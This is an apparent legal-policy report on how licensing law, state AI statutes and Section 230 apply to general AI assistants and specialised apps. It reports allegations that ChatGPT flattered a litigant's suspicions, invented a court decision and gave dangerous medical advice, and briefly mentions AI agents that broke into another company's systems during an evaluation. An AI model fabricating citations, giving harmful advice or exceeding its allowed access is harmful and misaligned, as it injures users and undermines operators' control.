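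DoNotPay had not tested whether these features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of the features produced, and it had never hired a lawyer to do so. The service combined a language-processing model, chatbot software and an API connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of them trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited questions, answered them all with the same irrelevant reply, and produced a half-page letter demanding money.

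The State Bar of California acted before the FTC did, opening an investigation into DoNotPay for unauthorised practice of law in November 2021. Two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the company kept using the phrase. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice alleging unauthorised practice. DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed the slogan and every product on its website that generated legal documents, but the FTC found that it kept using the slogan afterwards. Earlier that year the company had dropped a plan to use its software in a courtroom after threats from state bar associations, according to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over ‘World’s First Robot Lawyer’*.

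The FTC relied only on deception. It alleged that DoNotPay lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the service operated like a human lawyer, and that other claims were false, including that the service could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. Commissioner Ferguson voted for the complaint, but wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that his vote did not support the California Bar's claim, because the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He doubted that aggressively enforcing "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

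The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 settled the case without an admission by DoNotPay. The company had to pay $193,000, about the price of 5,400 of its two-month subscriptions, and notify customers who had joined between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not claim that a product performs like a lawyer or any other professional, such as a doctor, accountant or psychologist, unless it has reliable evidence based on the expertise of people in that field. The commissioners approved the order unanimously (FTC, 2025).

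Under this order, DoNotPay can go on selling legal documents without testing them, provided it makes no claims that need testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to require audits of the service and to make DoNotPay obtain similar audits from its AI developer. The FTC (2025) declined because it considered the order's rule on evidence sufficient. The order therefore places no duty on OpenAI, which supplied the model. That is reasonable on the FTC's theory, since OpenAI did not write the advertisements. The thin questionnaire behind the assault letter also suggests that much of the fault lay in DoNotPay's own design.

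### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life brought the first prominent test of licensing law against a general assistant. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the company over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims, and the court closed the case for good. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen it, and he replied that she could not.

According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion arguing that they had pressed her to sign a blank page. The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025 and found that she was merely having second thoughts. By then, or soon after, she had filed 21 further motions. She also added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which she filed dozens more. One filing cited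 a federal decision that does not exist, and ChatGPT supplied a summary of that decision when Nippon Life's side asked about it.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago in March 2026, alleging interference with a settlement contract, abuse of the legal process and unlicensed practice of law. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Such an order would go much further than the one against DoNotPay, which restricts what that company may advertise. ChatGPT drafts legal papers for anyone who asks, so OpenAI might have to make it refuse a large class of requests from people in Illinois.

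The complaint relies on the state's Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence. It leaves out the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which Kalish calls the obvious fit for a company that allegedly gives legal advice to customers. That choice leaves room for argument about who or what practised law. The older act still gives Nippon Life some support, because it also covers people who provide legal services "indirectly", which a company could do through its software.

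OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the insurer's suit in May. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. The company called ChatGPT a "helpful tool and research aid" that Dela Torre was entitled to use when representing herself, and noted that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. It argued that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's view as being that the insurer's complaint should be directed at users who misuse the product.

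OpenAI's best argument is about self-representation. Nobody thinks that a library practises law when it lends a litigant a book of forms, and a rule covering every aid to self-representation would leave many people without help. But a book of forms does not read a lawyer's letter, tell the client that her lawyer is manipulating her and then write her motion. Sony's customers in the Betamax case pressed the record button themselves, whereas ChatGPT wrote the words that Dela Torre filed.

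A tool can be useful without knowing anything, so OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT's legal usefulness while describing it as a predictor of the next word, although Kalish thinks the two descriptions conflict. But ignorance is no defence to unauthorised practice. In 1841 the Illinois court gave the ignorance of unlicensed advisers as a reason for the rule. OpenAI's argument is stronger against the other two claims. Interference with a contract requires that the defendant knew of the contract and meant to cause a breach, and it is hard to show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of this settlement.

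According to Kalish, Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is the defendant and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools under product liability law. It said that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited legal scholars who find that AI agents show signs the law associates with intention, such as persisting and changing strategy. OpenAI answered that the court should ask whether the AI "desired" the result.

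Nippon Life later pointed to OpenAI's account of the July breach of Hugging Face, in which the company called its agents "hyperfocused" on a goal. That wording fits poorly with the description of a next-word predictor, but it is weak evidence about Dela Torre. The behaviour of agents that broke into another company's systems during an evaluation reveals little about what a chatbot was doing when it drafted her motion in early 2025.

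Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that Nippon Life's case against OpenAI is about product design. It proposes separating legal information from unauthorised practice by how a system is built, regardless of accuracy or disclaimers. If courts adopted that test, changing its terms would do little for OpenAI unless ChatGPT's behaviour changed too. Nippon Life says that OpenAI amended its policies in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and treats the lack of an earlier ban as a sign of complicity.

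Kalish described the case as pending on 9 October 2026 and reported no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. The plaintiff is unusual for this kind of law because courts developed the rule to protect clients from bad advisers, and here the adviser's opponent is suing.

### Suits over medical advice

Users or their families brought three other suits in 2026. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

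The parents of a woman with epilepsy make a similar claim in another California lawsuit. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She died earlier in 2026. A third suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

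OpenAI's statement about what ChatGPT is for matters under device law but carries less weight under licensing rules, because an unlicensed person who prescribed treatment could not escape liability by saying that she never meant to replace a doctor. The harder issue is where giving information becomes practising medicine. Textbooks explain how doctors usually withdraw a drug, but a dated schedule of doses for one patient looks much more like a prescription. By that measure, the epilepsy case appears the strongest of the three, and the Winters case depends on exactly what ChatGPT told him about his symptoms. Some states have also passed laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians, but a chatbot can give dangerous treatment advice without claiming to be a doctor.

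The licensing claim may also be tactical. An injured person normally has to prove that the company was negligent. In California, breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim can create a presumption of negligence, so a finding of unlicensed practice could help the person win compensation.

### Asking for permission first

A company can also avoid the problem by becoming licensed. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the company behind Garfield AI. The software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, from the first letter to the debtor to the court documents.

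The regulator asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software takes a step only when the client approves it. It cannot propose case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for language models and where Dela Torre's invented citation arose. Garfield AI does well on the six marks of accountability. It has a licence and a regulator, named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance to pay for errors.

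English law makes that outcome easier to reach than American law does, because it reserves only certain legal activities, such as conducting litigation, and lets anyone give general legal advice. A general assistant therefore needs no licence to explain a contract to someone in Manchester, but a firm needs one to take a debtor to court on a client's behalf. Parliament based this difference in duties on the kind of work, so a general assistant that conducted litigation for customers would need a licence too, as Garfield AI does.

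In the United Kingdom, a business also needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to advise people on buying or selling particular investments. Customers of an authorised firm can complain to an ombudsman and may be able to claim from a compensation scheme if the firm fails. The FCA has warned that advice from general-purpose AI tools comes with neither protection. The European Securities and Markets Authority also warned investors in March 2025 that financial authorities neither authorise nor supervise publicly available AI tools.

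These warnings put the burden on the customer. Suppose someone asks a general assistant whether to move her pension savings into one named fund, and it tells her to. An authorised adviser who gave the same answer without asking about her age, debts and other savings would probably have broken the FCA's rules, and she could seek compensation. Regulators know that people use assistants this way, but their warnings don't give her anyone to claim compensation from.

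In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false statements about their use of AI. Both firms were already registered, as the law requires, so the cases were not about whether they were allowed to give advice.

### Who has faced enforcement

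| Defendant | Who acted | Legal theory | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | State Bar of California | Unauthorised practice of law | Cease-and-desist notice, June 2023 |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | SEC | False statements about use of AI | Penalties of $400,000 in total, March 2024 |
| DoNotPay | FTC | Deceptive advertising | $193,000 and a 20-year order, January 2025 |
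| OpenAI | Nippon Life | Unlicensed practice of law, interference with contract, abuse of process | Pending in October 2026 |
| OpenAI and Sam Altman | Scott Winters | Includes unlicensed practice of medicine | Filed July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Parents of a woman with epilepsy | Includes unlicensed practice of medicine | Filed 2026 |
| OpenAI | A man with mental health problems | Unlicensed medical advice | Filed 2026 |
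| Anthropic and OpenAI | FTC | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | Subpoenas confirmed October 2026 |

Public bodies imposed all the penalties in the table, and all of them fell on specialised firms. Private plaintiffs brought every suit against OpenAI. The table lists eight prominent actions, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little, even though the pattern looks like the asymmetry between rival products. Timing also matters, because more than three years passed between the California Bar's first inquiry and the FTC's final order against DoNotPay, while the suits against OpenAI are all less than a year old.

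Specialised firms also make bolder claims. Deception law punishes false claims, so it is more likely to apply to a company that calls its product a robot lawyer than to one that tells users not to rely on its product for professional advice. The FTC and SEC cases would probably have gone the same way if the firms had made the same claims about general assistants, so the cases are poor evidence that regulators treat a product more harshly because it is specialised.

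The California Bar's notice is better evidence, because unauthorised practice does not require a false claim. By June 2023 ChatGPT could also draft a demand letter, yet the table contains no action by a state bar against OpenAI. This comparison is still imperfect, because DoNotPay's slogan explicitly presented the company as a provider of legal services. Illinois law, for example, covers people who hold themselves out as providing such services as well as those who actually provide them. The first thing the California Bar obtained from DoNotPay was a promise to drop the slogan. A fairer test would be a case in which a bar pursued a modestly advertised legal application but left general assistants alone.

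The choice of defendant may also depend on who brings the case. An injured person wants a defendant that can pay, which makes OpenAI more attractive than a small application maker. A regulator with limited staff may prefer a case it can win quickly, such as one against a firm that advertises an untested robot lawyer.

The FTC's newest investigation suggests that public enforcers also pursue the companies behind general-purpose models. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change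 how it designs its models. By contrast, the DoNotPay order required that company to pay $193,000 and drop some of its slogans.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing, and the reported subjects do not include unlicensed legal or medical advice. The FTC could still extend the investigation to such advice under Section 5's ban on unfair practices. Unlike a deceptive practice, an unfair one does not require a false claim, so a company that had described its assistant accurately could still lose. The FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. If the company had warned users to consult a professional, the agency would have to prove that the warning did not give them a reasonable way to avoid the harm.

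## Do US state laws treat general chatbots differently from specialised ones?

Courts have to work out how licensing law, which predates computers, applies to software. Since 2024, state legislatures have also written statutes about AI itself, and the definitions in those statutes determine which products they regulate. Colorado's law on automated decisions mostly excludes general assistants. Whether the therapy laws cover general assistants depends on a few words in the statutes. The newest chatbot laws apply more clearly to general assistants than to many specialised tools.

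### Colorado's exclusion for tools that answer questions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, a home or a legal service. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination arising from a system's intended and contracted uses. Deployers, the businesses that used these systems, had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants about the system.

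One of the act's exclusions covered technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language under an "accepted use policy" prohibiting discriminatory or harmful content, unless the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Only systems that did so were high-risk anyway, so the exclusion exempted no system that would otherwise have been high-risk, although IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* describes certain chatbots under such a policy as outside the act. A recruiter who ranked CVs with a general assistant would have made it a high-risk system, whatever its policy prohibited.

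Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Lawmakers had postponed it to 30 June 2026, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

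The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its exclusion for natural-language tools now applies only if they are not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision and the tool's acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output in one.

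If the assistant's company has such a policy and the recruiter ranks the 200 CVs anyway, the result depends on whether "a person" in the act means only the company or also the recruiter. If only the company's intentions matter, the act doesn't cover the assistant. The recruiter has broken the company's terms of service, but the employer owes the applicants nothing under the act. If the recruiter's intentions count too, the employer has a deployer's duties. The second reading is better because the act elsewhere refers to uses intended "by the developer", so the broader phrase was probably deliberate. Another section also keeps deployers liable for discrimination when they use a tool in a way the developer did not intend.

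Under either reading, the assistant's company faces little legal risk. A developer must supply documents only if somebody marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the technology to influence such decisions. The company is also liable for discrimination under state law only to the extent that the customer used the product as the company intended, documented or advertised. Advertising broadly and never mentioning hiring therefore exposes a company to almost no liability in Colorado, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines that company could count as the provider of a high-risk system.

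The model supplier behind a specialised recruiting tool is also well protected. A component maker counts as a developer only if the component is meant for use in a covered product, and it is exempt if another firm built the component in without its "actual knowledge". This gives a supplier a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The toolmaker has no such protection, because it sells the tool for hiring.

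Even so, the toolmaker's burden is much lighter than it would have been under the 2024 act. It must describe the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, give notice of material updates and keep records for three years. It does not have to test the tool for discrimination. The employer must give notice that it uses the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Colorado therefore narrowed the gap between specialised and general products mainly by reducing the duties on specialised ones. The state also dropped legal services from the list of decisions and exempted medical devices under FDA oversight, so the symptom application may fall outside the act.

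Some details are unsettled because the attorney general has to write rules on human review and on explanations of adverse decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce complained in October that the final rules would come out only shortly before the January deadline, and asked for another twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

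California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. They bind the business that uses the technology, if that business is large enough for the state's privacy law to apply. A covered employer cannot avoid them by switching from a recruiting tool to a general assistant.

### Therapy laws and the words that decide their reach

Someone who has panic attacks might talk about them every night with an app sold as an AI therapist or with a general assistant. In 2025, three states passed laws relevant to this choice.

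Utah's HB 452, one of three AI bills the state's governor signed in March 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*), defines a mental health chatbot as one that holds conversations like those with a licensed therapist and that the supplier represents, "or a reasonable person would believe", can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Under the reasonable-person test, a general assistant could fall within the law even if its company never mentions mental health. Helping someone "manage" a condition is a low bar, and many people know that assistants will discuss panic attacks, though the company could argue that no reasonable person mistakes a tool for drafting emails for a therapist.

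The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires the suppliers it covers to disclose that their chatbot is AI. It also bars them from using what the user types to choose advertisements, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The law does not require suppliers to test their products, but it offers a defence against charges of unlicensed practice to those that keep a written safety policy, which must cover testing.

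Nevada's AB 406 is harsher. It bans only AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. A therapy app is therefore illegal in Nevada, while a general assistant can have the same conversation. Companies, including those that make general assistants, may not suggest that their products can deliver professional care. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's summary of the law, which puts fines at up to $15,000, makes the ban on providing care sound broader than it is.

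Under Illinois's HB 1806, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company can provide therapy without claiming to, and the law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health. However, it exempts publicly available self-help material that does not "purport to offer" therapy. If an assistant's answers count as self-help material, whether they are exempt depends on what the company claims. The definition leaves unclear whether a two-way conversation is "material", so it is uncertain how the law applies to general assistants.

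The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, passed in 2026, mostly binds licensed therapists. A therapist may not let software conduct therapeutic conversations with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time. That rule would not apply if the person with panic attacks used a general assistant without a therapist. The bill's other main provision bans anyone from presenting AI output as equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, so it would also apply to the assistant's company.

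These laws treat competing products very differently. They regulate what people expect from a chatbot more than the quality of the conversation. That is defensible, since someone who believes she is in therapy may stop looking for a therapist. But someone who confides in a general assistant every night may come to rely on it just as much.

### Chatbot laws that cover general assistants

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on capability, a company cannot avoid it by describing its product differently. A general assistant that remembers earlier conversations probably meets it. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use general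 assistants for many other things.

Operators of companion chatbots must have a published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. None of these duties concerns the accuracy of medical advice.

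From January 2027 Colorado will have a similar law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises the enacted text as covering AI systems open to the general public that "primarily" simulate human conversation. An ordinary general assistant easily fits that definition, though a company whose product mostly edits files and writes code might dispute "primarily". Operators of covered systems must estimate users' ages, protect minors, adopt a protocol for self-harm and report on it every year.

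Specialised products could be better off than general ones under Colorado's chatbot law. As amended by the House in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) exempted tools limited to a "narrow and discrete topic" if they could not produce sexual content or keep up a dialogue about suicide. It also excluded shopping assistants, customer service bots and products marketed to businesses. Exemptions seem to have remained important after the Senate's changes, since Fox and Shah (2026) titled their June commentary *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*. Under the April wording, an app that covers only chest symptoms might be exempt, while a general assistant answering the same questions would not be.

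Both states also restrict claims to professional status. California's AB 489 applies to anyone who develops or deploys AI and prohibits terms "in the advertising or functionality" of a product that imply a licensed human clinician is giving the advice. Because functionality includes what the chatbot writes, a general assistant that introduces itself as a nurse would break the law even if its company's advertising made no such claim. An assistant that calls itself an AI as good as a doctor might not, since it does not imply that a human is involved. Colorado's law would cover that claim, because it bans operators from stating that output is equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The original bill also banned implying this, but the summary of the enacted law mentions only stating it. Neither law covers wrong treatment advice from a chatbot that doesn't claim professional status,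 which leaves licensing suits like those against OpenAI as a possible remedy.

### Laws for the largest developers

Three states regulate the companies that build the most capable models, whatever their products are for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

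New York's RAISE Act, which AI Law Tracker lists as starting on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. It will require developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

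These laws target catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types listed in the law, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

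If an assistant answers ten million questions about chest pain in a year, and one answer in 100,000 wrongly reassures someone who then dies of a heart attack, 100 people die, twice the statutory threshold. Their deaths would still not count, because each is a separate incident and bad medical advice is not on the list. Nor would the harm count if an assistant gave thousands of people the wrong deadline for an appeal.

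SB 53 may still help indirectly with ordinary harms. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer has to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The FDA or a court could cite that document as evidence of what the company meant the model to do.

### Who has duties, and for what harm

| Law | Start | Who has duties | Harm it addresses | Is a general assistant inside? |
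|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Never took effect | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Discrimination in important decisions | Only when somebody used it for such a decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Developers and deployers of decision technology | Unexplained or mistaken decisions | Its company mostly has no duties; an employer that uses it to rank applicants probably does |
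| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Misuse of private data, deception | Arguable |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | AI providers and clinicians | Unlicensed mental health care | Inside the ban on claims, outside the ban on therapy products |
| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy | Unlicensed therapy | Uncertain |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Self-harm, harm to minors | Probably |
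| California AB 489 | January 2026 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI | False impression of a licensed clinician | Yes |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | January 2027 | Operators of public chatbots | Self-harm, harm to minors, false professional claims | Yes |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Catastrophe | The model beneath it is, if large enough |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophe | The same |
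| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophe | The same |

This table makes it hard to argue that model developers are lightly regulated in general, though that is a common complaint. A company that trains a frontier model and runs a popular assistant in California has to publish a safety framework, report incidents, maintain a suicide protocol and stop its chatbot from posing as a nurse, while a small firm selling a recruiting tool in Colorado has to write some documents.

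The complaint is accurate about advice, since no law in the table requires the company behind a general assistant to show that its medical or legal answers are sound. But none requires this of specialised applications either, and Utah's optional defence comes closest. In the United States, the specialised maker's duty to prove that its product works comes mainly from the FDA, and state AI statutes add little.

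The complaint also holds for a company that only supplies a model to others. The companion and professional-claims laws mostly apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public. If a start-up builds a companion chatbot on another company's model, the start-up needs the suicide protocol, while the supplier, if it is large enough, has to plan for the risk of biological weapons.

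## Can a model provider claim the protection that internet platforms have?

State AI statutes rarely deal with wrong answers, so people harmed by a chatbot's advice mostly have to sue under older law. Internet platforms have strong defences against such lawsuits, and a model provider may try to use them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a platform as the speaker of its users' words, and the Supreme Court has narrowed liability for helping someone else do wrong. The EU exempts companies from liability when they merely store what users supply. These protections fit companies that handle other people's material, so a model provider's defence depends largely on whether the model's answers count as someone else's.

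### Whose words Section 230 covers

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The central sentence, reproduced in EFF's *Section 230* (2019), bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Someone libelled in a letter can sue the author and a newspaper that prints it, but can't sue Facebook if the author posts it there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* lists exceptions to Section 230 for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

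A company must meet three conditions to use the defence. It must run an "interactive computer service", which *47 USCS § 230* defines broadly enough to cover any service that gives many users access to a server. The claim must treat the company as a publisher or speaker, and someone else must have provided the information. A chatbot company easily meets the first condition, and the second depends on how the injured person frames the claim. The third is difficult because § 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same words, and a platform has no protection for content it helped to develop.

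The leading case on what counts as development is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before searching, users had to choose their sex and sexual orientation from set answers and disclose whether children would live with them. The site also asked for their preferences on the same points and used the answers to filter results. Two housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and that Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, even though some users wrote discriminatory remarks there. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* applies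 the court's test to AI.

The court also gave a hypothetical about editing. A site keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because the deletion creates the libel.

Losing Section 230 protection does not in itself make a company liable. Four years after the Ninth Circuit denied Roommates.com part of that protection, the same court decided that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a flatmate, and the company won.

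### A general assistant's own answer

Suppose a general assistant tells the person with chest pain that they probably have indigestion and should rest. The person described their symptoms truthfully, and the dangerous part is the reassurance, which no user wrote. Under the Roommates.com test, the assistant's company supplied everything that makes the answer harmful.

The company could reply that its model learned from text that millions of other people wrote, and that the assistant merely processes that text. The statute gives this argument some support, because the services it protects include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

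Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed those words in February 2023, at the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State (ISIS) attackers killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube recommended the group's videos. Gorsuch said that AI could already generate poetry and polemics, and that this went beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. He assumed, for the sake of a question about recommendations, that such content was unprotected. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230, and his remark has no legal force.

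It is still a sensible reading of the statute. An assistant that summarises a page the user has uploaded could be "digesting" it. An assistant that diagnoses someone from three symptoms is making a new statement about a person who does not appear in its training text.

The company could instead argue that the chatbot is the other content provider. But the statute requires a "person or entity", and OpenAI has told the court in Nippon Life's suit that ChatGPT "is not a person". Former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, also thinks the section does not protect the company behind a chatbot, according to the magazine Reason. His opinion doesn't bind a court. A better reason for agreeing with him is that Section 230 normally leaves the victim an author to sue, whereas the person with chest pain would have nobody to sue if it covered the assistant's answer.

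### What courts have decided about generated text

As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI, according to Daily Journal. Few companies have tested whether it applies. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot company Character.AI did not raise the defence when a mother sued it over her son's death. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but even without such a law, companies have reason to doubt that Section 230 covers their chatbots.

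The most relevant ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors alleged that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had tricked them into buying a Chinese penny stock. The scammers used a Meta tool that generates more text and images to promote an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the words were still Meta's creation. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit in which the scammers had made the advertisements themselves and Meta's algorithms had only spread them.

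*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 does not cover newly generated material but may cover text that a model repeats word for word from a user or a source. On this reading, the company behind an assistant is in a weaker position than Meta was. Meta could point to fraudsters who had thought of the false promise, whereas the person with chest pain made no false statement. But *Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on unproven allegations.

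The investors also lost in the end. In June Seeborg dismissed their case because federal securities law barred their state-law claims if Meta had helped to write the false statements. Another judge in the same district followed his ruling in July.

Other decisions suggest that what a company does with AI matters more than whether it uses AI. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a court let a platform keep its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok protection for recommending a dangerous user-made "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech. By that reasoning, an answer composed by a company's model is almost certainly the company's own speech.

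Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when a company asks for early dismissal. The firm has represented OpenAI, so it has little reason to exaggerate the trend.

Section 230 is valuable largely because it can end a case early, which spares a company the cost of handing over documents and going to trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals that Meta had brought before trial. Under Judge Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a company that loses on Section 230 cannot appeal that ruling immediately. In federal courts in the western states, a model provider with a doubtful claim to the protection would therefore probably have to defend the rest of the case before it could appeal.

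### A model inside another firm's application

When a model answers inside another firm's application, the model's developer and that firm may both have helped to create the words. Morrison Foerster (2026) asks whether the output is the developer's speech or the deploying platform's, but under the statute it can be both.

If the symptom application's guideline database wrongly advises rest for a tight chest and the model repeats this, the supplier has a fair argument that the harmful information came from its customer and that the model only digested it. If the database correctly recommends calling an ambulance and the model's summary leaves that out, the supplier is in the position of the site that deleted the word "not". The same division applies to the recruiting tool. A toolmaker that instructs the model to prefer applicants under forty has contributed the discrimination, much as Roommates.com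 did with its menus. If the toolmaker's instructions are neutral and the model still ranks older applicants lower, the supplier has contributed it.

The application's maker can also try the defence by arguing that the answer came from "another information content provider", namely the supplier. It would be odd if the company that sold the medical product escaped liability and left it with the company that has fewer duties. The argument is strongest for a firm that passes a question to the model and displays the reply unchanged. It is weak for the symptom application's maker, which wrote the instructions, chose the guidelines and invited people to ask about chest pain.

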